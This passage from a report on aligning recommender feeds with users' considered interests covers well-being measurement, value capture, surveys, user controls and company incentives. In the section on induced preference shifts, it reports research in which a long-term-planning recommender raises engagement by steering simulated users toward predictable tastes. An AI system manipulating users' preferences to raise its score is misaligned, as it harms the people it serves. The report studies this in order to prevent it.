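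One of their rules allows the system to recommend a place only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the trip, and the restaurant could pass. The other allows a recommendation only if the system expects the user to lose no more than a set amount compared with the best alternative. The restaurant fails if that amount is 1. When no place passes, the system can withhold a recommendation.

Uğurel and Yabe tested these rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real user's evening would have been like without the recommendation. They add that randomly withholding recommendations on a large scale raises ethical and commercial concerns. That seems too pessimistic, since companies routinely withhold features from holdout groups. But a holdout group can show only the average effect of recommendations, not what would have happened to a particular user without them.

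A fulfilling life is much harder to optimise for than a good dinner. The outcome may arrive years after the recommendation, and a new job or a divorce will usually affect it far more than a feed does. Fulfilment also describes a life as a whole, so if someone is happier in July, nobody can say which of the thousands of posts she saw that spring contributed.

An A/B test can allow for these other causes, but they still make people's answers vary, and the smaller the effect, the more people it takes to detect it. The number needed in each group is roughly

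2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.01, the answer is about 157,000 people per group.

An effect that small may still matter. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2, then 0.01 standard deviations is equivalent to one person in fifty moving up by a point, or 20 million people on a service with a billion users. But the test needs 157,000 survey responses in each group. If only one in twenty users answers, the company needs more than three million users in each group.

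The experiment measures only the overall difference between the two feeds, with the new one better by 0.01 standard deviations. A ranking formula needs a number for every post. If each user saw 100 posts a day for 90 days and all 9,000 contributed equally to the effect, each post made a difference of about a millionth of a standard deviation. Detecting the effect of a single post in the same way would take about 13 trillion people per group.

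The largest services could test whole categories of posts instead, or the weights in their formulas. But they would learn what is good for users on average, and Omar may not be average. Stray and colleagues hope that algorithms can eventually pursue long-term outcomes for each person, though they say this may require measures that are cheap and accurate for individuals.

### What companies have found

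Large companies have run experiments of this kind. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move well-being and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate its shift towards "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and users from whom they had been withheld for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of 0.01. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change.

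Feeds may still change people's lives despite these results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that what looks like a 1% change for all users may really be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Likewise, an average effect of 0.01 could be an effect of 0.1 on one user in ten. If the company knew who those users were, it would need fewer than 1,600 of them in each group to detect the effect. Experiments on individuals also miss effects that depend on everybody using the service, such as the campus-wide trap Bursztyn and colleagues described.

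Narrower goals have been easier to reach. One company at the workshop said it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but found it quite difficult to increase general well-being.

Many services now say they optimise for "long-term value". According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), this mostly means retention or sustained engagement, and optimising recommenders for long-term well-being remains an open challenge.

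### Goals that people don't yet understand

Self-improvement would be hard to specify even if measuring it took no effort. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to appreciate classical music. She hardly finds any value in the music yet, so that value can't be her reason for listening. Thinking about her grade may keep her going, but she would admit that the grade isn't the point. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic". The student acts on a rough idea of a value and knows that the idea is inadequate. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value they already grasp, as when a student just wants the top mark.

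An ambitious user can tell a service what to aim for, but an aspiring user can only partly do so. Suppose Nadia asks a video site to help her become a good guitarist, which she pictures as someone who can play ten songs at a party. The site could optimise for that by teaching her where to put her fingers and skipping the rhythm exercises, which bore her. After two years with a good teacher, she might instead care most about timing and listening to other players, and think the ten songs were a poor goal. She can rank these two futures now, but only by a standard she is trying to improve.

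L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. Someone who is undecided can't find out by imagining it what being a parent would be like for her, and if she has a child, she will judge the result with a parent's preferences. Her friends may be glad they had children, but that doesn't settle the matter, since the people who become vampires in Paul's imaginary example are also delighted with the change. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

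Learning the guitar is a much milder case, and Nadia can tell the site how many hours she can spare, whose playing she admires and which teacher she trusts. The site could follow that teacher's syllabus. But then the teacher, who already understands the goal, supplies its content, and Nadia's preferences only determine who the teacher is.

### When the score becomes the goal

The site might also give Nadia a score, such as the number of days in a row she has practised. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) explains why this can go wrong. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target.

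Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own life. For example, someone may join Twitter to have fun and meet people but come to care more about likes and followers. People aspiring to new values seem especially vulnerable, because those values are still forming.

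A person can use a number without being captured by it. She might count steps for a few months, then ask whether her body feels better, and change the target if it doesn't. Capture can be hard to notice, because people may go on describing their values as before. An academic may still say that she cares about truth while judging her articles by how often other people cite them.

Unlike Goodhart's law, value capture changes the goal itself. When creators padded their videos, YouTube could see that watch time no longer tracked what it wanted, because it still wanted something else. If Nadia comes to care more about her streak than about music, she no longer sees a gap between the measure and her goal, and she'll tell a survey that she is delighted with her 200 days.

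Nguyen's most detailed evidence comes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of what happened after *US News and World Report* began to rank American law schools. Applicants had previously chosen between schools with different missions, often after some soul-searching, but the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. Some students were sensibly responding to employers, who also cared about the rankings, but most seemed to care about rank itself. For steps and likes, Nguyen gives recognisable examples but no measurements. Many people also buy a Fitbit because they want it to push them, and if it makes them more active, they may reasonably think it was worth giving up some control over their goals.

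### Changing the user to suit the feed

A step counter can have this effect without learning anything about its owner. A recommender that learns from its users can also raise its score by changing what they want. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more material for them or because people who have them click more predictably. A system trained to maximise clicks over several months will therefore do better if users acquire those tastes, and it may learn to steer users towards them without anyone intending it.

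*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. The researchers train a model on the company's existing records of what it showed people and what they picked. The model infers each user's current preferences, assuming a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers then run the new recommender on simulated users. It offers some items, the model predicts which one the user will pick and how the user's preferences will change, and the process repeats.

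They compare the resulting preferences with two baselines: what the user liked at the start, and what the user would have come to like if the feed had shown random items, which they call the "natural" shift. One version of the recommender is also rewarded in training for showing items that the user would have valued under both baselines.

The test simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle and who chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. The table shows the total fit between the items they picked and each set of tastes over a series of recommendations.

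| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with baselines in its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner got the most engagement (first column) by moving users to a part of the circle where they were easy to predict. What they picked there was worth about nothing by their original tastes. Including the baselines mostly prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company might not.

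These results relied on full knowledge of how the simulated users behaved. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's total across the three measures, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

They deliberately chose a setting in which shifting people's tastes would be advantageous, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts occur in practice. Their method can also penalise good changes. If the site led Nadia to love flamenco, that could count against the site just as a new taste for political quarrels would.

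On a real service, it can be hard to tell whether the users have changed or the system has learned more about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video service that tried to get people to go to bed by promoting videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. In the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that could receive these videos, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

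Luo and colleagues think that many of these users already liked celebrity videos, but that the recommender had rarely shown them any and so had little data on this preference. On this account, the campaign exposed an existing taste rather than creating a new one. The researchers describe the result as a better match between people and videos, but they measured use rather than sleep or well-being. The campaign was also about rest, yet users watched more videos at 3 a.m.

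### Earlier wishes and later ones

If people's preferences do change, a service has to decide which ones to serve. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but is so addictive that the user wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The supply is unlimited, so he can always fulfil this desire at once. He now fulfils one more strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would say his life has improved. Parfit thought desire theorists should therefore stop adding up fulfilled desires and ask which whole life a person would prefer. That helps in the drug case, but preferences between whole lives can change too.

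*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing scores −100, because Bob dislikes it, and each later one scores +100, because by then he approves. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him produces a higher total score from the third showing onward.

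The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment the system should go by, and find a fault in each:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converting him pays at once, since his earlier objection counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
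| That of the Bob who would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping him develop any better than that |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not change how he develops | There may be almost nothing left for it to do |
| Bob's right now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one version of Bob, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the version |
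| That of every possible Bob, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Satisfying people's original wishes can make them miserable. The paper adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wish would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

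Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe different situations. Suppose the system plays string quartets to Callard's student, who finds the first one tedious and enjoys all the later ones. The numbers could be exactly the same as in Bob's case, but most people would want the system to play the quartets.

The obvious difference is that the student wanted to change and Bob didn't. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people want their future preferences to be. A service could ask its users first and change their tastes only in ways they approve. This would protect Bob and still let the student have her quartets. It would also rule out changes that people never asked for but are later glad of, as when a friend drags someone to choir practice.

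It also would not settle what to do about Alice, from the beginning of the same paper. For the sake of her health, she tells her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant still has to choose which to follow.

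## Does asking users solve the problem?

Unlike Alice, who gave her assistant instructions, most people who open a feed have given it none. A service can ask them what they want through anything from a single tap on a five-point scale to months of joint design work. The more demanding methods can get closer to a person's reflective preferences, but fewer people will put up with them.

### A question about one video

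An item-level survey takes a second or two to answer. YouTube has asked viewers what they thought of a video, and Facebook has asked whether a post was worth people's time. The service asks a small random sample of users and stores each answer with what it knows about the user, the item and what the user did with it. A model trained on these records can estimate what users who weren't surveyed would say about videos they haven't seen. The ranking formula includes this estimate as one more prediction with its own weight. Cunningham and colleagues point out that predicting a survey answer is no different in principle from predicting a like.

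Survey answers contain information that likes don't. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a survey can ask which. A few very active users produce most of the likes and comments, so a model trained on engagement learns mainly about them. A service can instead survey users at random, though it can't control who answers.

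The predictions are poor for any single item. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, with better results in some cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in what people say. They may still be worth having, because a feed only needs to be better on average. If predicted and actual answers both follow a bell curve and the service picks the tenth of videos with the highest predictions, the actual answers for those videos will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is about a third of a point.

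Users' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People give nearly everything a 4 or a 5, which is why YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low bar. Platforms have also found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Both answers may be sincere, so the company has to decide which to use in the formula.

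Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company now uses a model trained on surveys to help rank Facebook's short videos, and reports that this raised satisfaction as well as engagement. Meta asks users "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that before the surveys, Meta put the match between its recommendations and users' true interests at only 48.3%. But "true interests" presumably means whatever people say in reply to that question. Ruth could truthfully give five out of five to both a baking video and a documentary about the Ottoman Empire, and the site would still have no basis for choosing which to put at the top of her page.

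### A guess before watching

Surveys like these mostly ask about things people have already seen, but a recommender has to predict how they will react to things they haven't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested whether people can make that prediction themselves. They used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films from half a star to five stars.

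Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked members whether they had seen a particular film. Those who hadn't could guess how they would rate it. Members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. In 551 cases, a member made a guess and then rated the film at least a day later. Chen and his co-authors compared these guesses with predictions from the site and from three recommenders they trained themselves.

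| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| The three trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's own system | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column shows how often each method picked the film a member later rated higher, out of two the member rated differently. Random guessing would score 50%. The members' lead over the trained recommenders here is small enough to be chance, even though putting films in order for one person is most of what a recommender does. Members were more clearly better at predicting how much they would like a particular film. Adding their guess to everything the recommenders knew cut the average squared error by 26%. Their earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film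 itself, so a site would have to keep asking to get this benefit.

Someone who guesses they would give a film four stars may later give it four stars to be consistent. The researchers could check for this using 238 guesses about films that members said they hadn't seen but had in fact rated, typically about four years earlier. A guess can't influence an earlier rating, and these guesses still correlated with the old ratings at 0.67. On these films, though, two of the trained recommenders did slightly better than the members (0.70 and 0.73). Most of the films were older and well known, and the members were some of the site's heaviest users, so the recommenders had plenty of data.

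The 551 cases are also unrepresentative, because members went on to rate about 10% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one. Members were still ahead after the data were reweighted to allow for this, but there is little direct evidence about films that people expected to hate.

Psychologists who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, would have rated the members' chances lower. Chen and colleagues summarise the main findings. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell showed in 1992 that people mispredict how their liking for something will change as they get more of it. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people overestimate how strongly they will react to future events and how long the feeling will last. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and co-authors, people predicted their enjoyment of an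 event better from a stranger's report of it than from information about the event itself, though they believed the information would be more useful. Recommenders similarly predict one person's reaction from the reactions of others.

These findings don't really contradict the MovieLens result. People can exaggerate how long a treat will please them and still know which of two treats they would prefer. Watching films is also familiar, especially to people who have rated hundreds of them. Nadia's guess about how much she'll enjoy the guitar after two years of practice is much closer to what Kahneman and Snell studied, and there is less reason to trust it.

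People can also correctly predict how they will rate something without endorsing the choice to spend time on it. Someone may expect to give a thriller five stars, do so, and still regret staying up for it.

### What people would ideally read

A survey can ask people directly what they would ideally want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they would "ACTUALLY" and "IDEALLY" want to read each one. The researchers then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from each person's reactions to the other 42, including whether they were inclined to save an article for later.

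Next, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some received the article the models predicted they would actually want most, others received the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, and the rest received a random one. The models inferred these people's ideals without anyone asking about them, much as the maker of Kleinberg et al.'s smart pantry would infer the regrets of customers it had never surveyed.

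The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal picks were different articles. (If the three groups were about equal in size, the two picks were the same for roughly four people in ten.) Except in the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
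| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on the articles chosen to match their ideals and enjoyed them less, but thought the articles had done them more good. This is the best experimental evidence in this report that a service can learn something about people's ideals and act on it.

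Each participant was required to read just one article, including the 60% of the ideal group who hadn't chosen to read it. The models for ideal preferences tended to select personal finance tips, while those for actual preferences tended to select a paternity scandal. Readers of the finance tips may have felt better off simply because such tips are supposed to make people better off. Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether anyone saved money. Even in the ideal group, the average answer about being better off was just below the middle of the scale. Putting "ideally" in capital letters in the question could also easily lead people to describe someone they'd like to be, which was the worry about Emma Bovary.

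### Buttons that few people press

People can use controls such as a "not interested" button whenever they care enough to, but few do. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that fewer than 10% of their users used any control other than following accounts. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

One reason is that many people don't know the buttons exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% had never heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 82.8% had used it to remove recommendations, and they found it modestly effective (3.42 out of 5). Nearly half of the whole sample had therefore used the button, which suggests that people are willing to give this kind of feedback once they know how. One platform told the workshop that making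 its controls easier to find had increased their use up to tenfold.

Defaults matter even more. Internal Meta documents cited in a court case describe a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Many people kept whichever setting they were given, so the share who want likes hidden could be almost anything between those two figures.

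Feedback buttons can help all users even when few people press them. Facebook trained a model on presses of the small cross that removes a post, used it to predict which posts people would dislike, and found that users' "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%. But platforms have to be careful with such signals, because some people report or hide posts to bury them for others.

Topic settings let users state their interests in more general terms. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a mobile news app had selected with what they clicked on between January and June 2026. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their selected interests, but the figure was still 62% when each user was matched with someone else's interests. The overlap with people's top three categories was much lower, with a median of 0.2. A user who selected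 politics, science and sport but mostly clicked on politics, crime and celebrities would have this score, because one of the five categories is shared. Stated interests seem to capture a person's main subject and miss most of the rest, though some of the mismatch may come from people selecting subjects, such as science, that they wished they read more about.

The controls have changed fairly little. A YouTube guide from around 2021 lists surveys, a choice of topics, and ways to remove a recommendation or clear the viewing history. Facebook's October 2025 update to its short videos included a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe the controls in platforms' feeds similarly, as occasional surveys and buttons for more or less of something. A user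 who wants "less video that keeps me up at night" has to press these buttons dozens of times and guess whether it has worked.

### Saying it in words

Language models let people write down what they want from a feed. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that users could talk to, and researchers have since built several feeds that accept plain-language instructions. Participants in the 2024 workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who won't tap a button would write whole sentences. Barua and her co-authors add that even people who are keen to set up their feed gradually forget to keep it up to date.

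Their own system, Compass, is designed to solve this by prompting people about their preferences while they watch. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user names a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model expands the name into a short list of what the topic covers. When the software can't determine whether a video fits a topic, it prompts the user. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding video games to their "Avoid" topics.

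Compass then acts on the answers. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" topic before the user reaches them. If fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match a "See More" topic, it searches for suitable ones and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab. This simulated behaviour is meant to teach YouTube's recommender to offer more of them. When that is too slow, Compass inserts a matching video directly into the feed.

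Fifteen people tried the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full version. The other seven used a manual version, in which they could set the same preferences but had to remember to update them and press a button to realign the feed. In the full version, 49.3% of the videos people saw were wanted, meaning they matched a "See More" topic, compared with 20.3% in the manual version. People using the full version revised their preferences 92 times in total. Those using the manual version did so once, and one of them forgot the software was there.

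These numbers are very uncertain because the groups had only eight and seven people. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of the results, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 48 percentage points. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive. They recruited participants through personal connections and paid them $80 each. They compared Compass with a manual version of itself, so the study can't show how much either version improved on ordinary YouTube. The difference between the groups in how well they felt they had spent their time wasn't statistically significant.

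The preferences people gave Compass included "Beatles History", "New York Restaurants" and "Champions League". Hardly anyone mentioned pace, variety or watching compulsively, although the researchers had designed Compass to draw out reflective preferences. A feed with more Beatles history is probably better for someone who likes the Beatles, but it doesn't address the problem that Allcott and colleagues measured, which was how long people stay.

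### A feed for somebody else

People may think harder about what a feed should contain if they have to build one. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Each participant described that person's ideal feed, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15, explaining their decisions aloud. Afterwards, they saw the same posts ranked by number of Facebook reactions.

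The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. They put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most participants found them more satisfying. They also mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did. That is more hopeful than the result Milli and colleagues got from people's answers about their own timelines, which produced a feed closer to the reader's side. But people may well choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than they would for themselves. One participant, for example, thought it would be good for the invented person "to consider what the general opinion is".

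The researchers had participants design a feed for an invented person, partly to reduce the temptation to look good. This probably helps with embarrassment about their own habits, but a participant designing a feed for a teenager while a researcher listens on Zoom still has a strong reason to sound responsible.

The study included only people whose reactions to posts differed from what they said they wanted. In a survey beforehand, respondents had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone had reacted to a low-quality type of post and then given that type one coin or none. They excluded the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap, not how common it is. So the study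 can't show that young people in general want something other than what they click on. The test was also easy to meet, because anyone who spread the ten coins as evenly as possible would give six of the eight posts a single coin, without wishing to avoid any of them.

Four participants ended up with something like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company wants people to stay. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, so they chose eye-catching posts. Asking these two for their values wouldn't have been enough, since they had good values but lacked the information to apply them.

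### Finding a wish or forming one

Asking people what they want from a feed seems partly to reveal preferences they already had and partly to prompt them to form new ones. Similarly, someone may make summer plans because a friend asked about them.

The MovieLens guesses are most like a thermometer reading, because a later rating can confirm them. Compass users mostly wrote their preferences in reaction to a video that had just appeared or to something in their day. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study realised only during the interview that they didn't always care about their own feed. Another said that many users don't have a strong preference, and a third said that someone might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. Infante and colleagues would expect roughly this, and answering a survey might lead people like these to settle on a preference.

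That needn't be a bad thing. Callard's music student came to care about string quartets with a teacher's help, and good teachers ask a lot of questions. But whoever asks can influence the answer without either side noticing. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were shown a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. A user who accepts Compass's suggestion to avoid video games may have discovered that she is tired of them, or she may have agreed because the suggestion was on the screen. Users turned down fewer of its prompts as the sessions went on. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions became more accurate, but people may also have got used to saying yes.

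*Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, from the research group Forethought, goes much further. It proposes recommenders trained on what users endorse in the long term, and an AI coach that asks people probing questions about their situation and pushes back on their answers. Both are designs with no results so far. A coach that pushes back would at least not encourage lazy agreement, but it would also influence what people end up wanting more than any five-point scale would.

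### Who writes the questions

In every study so far, someone other than the user chose what to ask. Meta chose the word "interests", and Khambatta and colleagues chose "ideally". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change to its ranking. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Hiding misinformation may have been right, but if the employees are right about the survey, Facebook had decided what it wanted to demote before it asked anyone, and the survey mainly made the decision look like the users' own.

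*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should help decide what a recommender is for. Usually, designers have an idea, test it on old data and then run an A/B test, so users only react to what others have designed. The paper describes a scale of alternatives. At the lowest level, consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. At the highest, co-production, users and others affected by the system have an equal say in its goals, how to measure success, and whether to launch it at all.

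Ekstrand and colleagues give an example from schools. Some of them had interviewed teachers who were looking for non-fiction for their pupils. The teachers wanted texts that were free, matched their pupils' interests and the curriculum, and weren't too hard to read, but search engines often led them to articles behind a paywall. An engineer could have guessed some of what they wanted, but counting clicks on articles the teachers couldn't open would never have shown that the texts needed to be free and not too hard. Ekstrand and colleagues also want teachers to help design the objectives and the tests, since teachers know best what works in their classrooms.

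This would deal with loaded questions better than any survey, but it is by far the most expensive way of asking. Engineers' measures are hard even for specialists to interpret, and some effects, such as whether a system treats all authors fairly, don't show up in any one person's recommendations. The participants may disagree. They also make their decisions in a meeting, so a video site designed this way might serve Ruth better when she is saving documentaries on Sunday than when she is tired at nine in the evening.

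In their paper, Ekstrand and colleagues argue for an approach but don't test it, and they say that most of the methods still have to be developed. They expect the work to begin with small systems for well-defined purposes, such as a reading tool for schools or a catalogue run by a group of artists. Nobody knows how to involve a billion users in designing a service, and the researchers suppose that designs for global services will have to be put together from many local ones.

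## Do services fail because they cannot tell what users want, or because serving it does not pay?

Ekstrand and colleagues propose designing a feed together with its users. This costs far more than counting clicks, so a company needs a reason to pay for it. Some people think companies would gladly give users what they want if they could measure it, while others think companies already know enough and choose what makes them money.

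### Two explanations

Vendrov and Nixon asked why recommenders weren't already serving their users better. If people value a better feed, somebody should already be making money by providing one. They concluded that at least one of three things must be true: better recommenders aren't worth much money, they are extremely hard to build, or the solution is a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, so each company waits for another to pay. They attributed the problem to a combination of the last two.

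They compared the situation with AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular for recognising images. Google neither invented nor funded it, but invested heavily once it worked. They called better feed recommenders "inevitable" because they expected money and talent to follow in the same way once there was enough evidence that such a recommender was practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that point three years closer. They also thought it about 30% likely that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

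The rival explanation, which they set aside with little argument, is that better recommenders may not be worth much money to the companies. A service that lives on advertising sells its users' attention, and an advertisement seen during an hour someone regrets can earn as much as one seen during an hour she enjoyed. Suppose advertisements bring in 12 cents per hour of use, and a woman spends an hour a day on her feed. If a better feed gives her everything she wanted in 45 minutes, the company's daily revenue from her falls from 12 cents to 9. If she would have used the old feed for three years, the better one must keep her for four years to bring in the same revenue, and it earns the company more only if she stays longer than that. If she was going to stay anyway because her friends are there, the company loses a quarter of its revenue from her.

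With a subscription, the company earns nothing more from the extra fifteen minutes, but it earns money every month she doesn't cancel, including the months when she forgets she has it.

In this example, the company can't know whether the better feed pays until it knows how long people stay, so the two explanations can both be true. Even a company that cares only about profit has a measurement problem, though an easier one than finding out what is good for its users.

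### What longer tests found

Critics of engagement ranking often ask for a chronological feed, and several companies have tested something close to one. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results:

| Service and start of test | Measured over | Change with a mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
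| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, 2016 | several years | about 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These tests show how much money engagement ranking can bring in, since a company that sells advertisements would be reluctant to give up a fifth of its users' time. They don't show that users lost anything. If self-control problems account for 31% of app use, as Allcott and colleagues estimated, some people may have been glad to spend 20% less time. But the chronological feeds weren't clearly better either. In the 2020 tests, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores that ranked such posts lower.

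The quality scores are a better test of the two explanations. They usually reduce engagement at first, because people click on a lot of rubbish. Facebook removed many of the scores from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. Removing the scores for clickbait and for links to pages that exist mainly to show advertisements mattered most. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted tabloid-like videos, with watch time lower at three weeks but higher by three months.

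In both cases a launch test of a week or two would probably have favoured the trashier feed, and the company would have got less of the activity it was trying to increase. Incentives inside the company might explain that mistake better than greed does, because a team with a goal for the next six months gains little from an effect that appears in the second year. Longer tests would help, but a company can't wait two years before every change to its feed.

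These are only two experiments, and nobody has published a list of the improvements that permanently reduced the time people spend on a company's service. Participants in the 2024 workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise long-term retention. They also gave other reasons for using the scores, such as keeping advertisers, regulators and app stores happy, so a company's use of a quality score doesn't prove that the score pays by raising retention.

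Even a perfect measure of retention would not measure benefit. People can come back out of habit, or for fear of being the only student on campus without TikTok. Conversely, if a recommender helped people get fitter or see more of their friends, as Vendrov and Nixon hoped, some users would open the app less because they would be out running or at dinner.

Companies have tried to measure satisfaction directly, with little success. Facebook's shift towards "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and most other changes moved such answers too little to detect. A 2020 internal document described these measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. This is decent evidence that services fail because they cannot tell what users want, since even a conscientious manager would struggle to defend a change that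 clearly reduced time spent if the only support for it was a survey result that might be noise.

But companies have had some knowledge of what users want. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". According to a Chinese newspaper report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), lawyers at a trial in Los Angeles in 2026 produced a 2015 Meta document about using teenagers' psychological weak points to keep more of them on its services. Better measurement of what users want would not have changed the minds of people who wanted to do this.

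The most informative evidence would come from a company that knows a change would make users better off but permanently lose it money. Few such cases are public. In 2018, Facebook accepted a 5% fall in time spent, which counts against the most cynical version of the incentive explanation. Its newer survey model for short videos raised both satisfaction and engagement, so adopting it required no sacrifice.

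### Five other rankings

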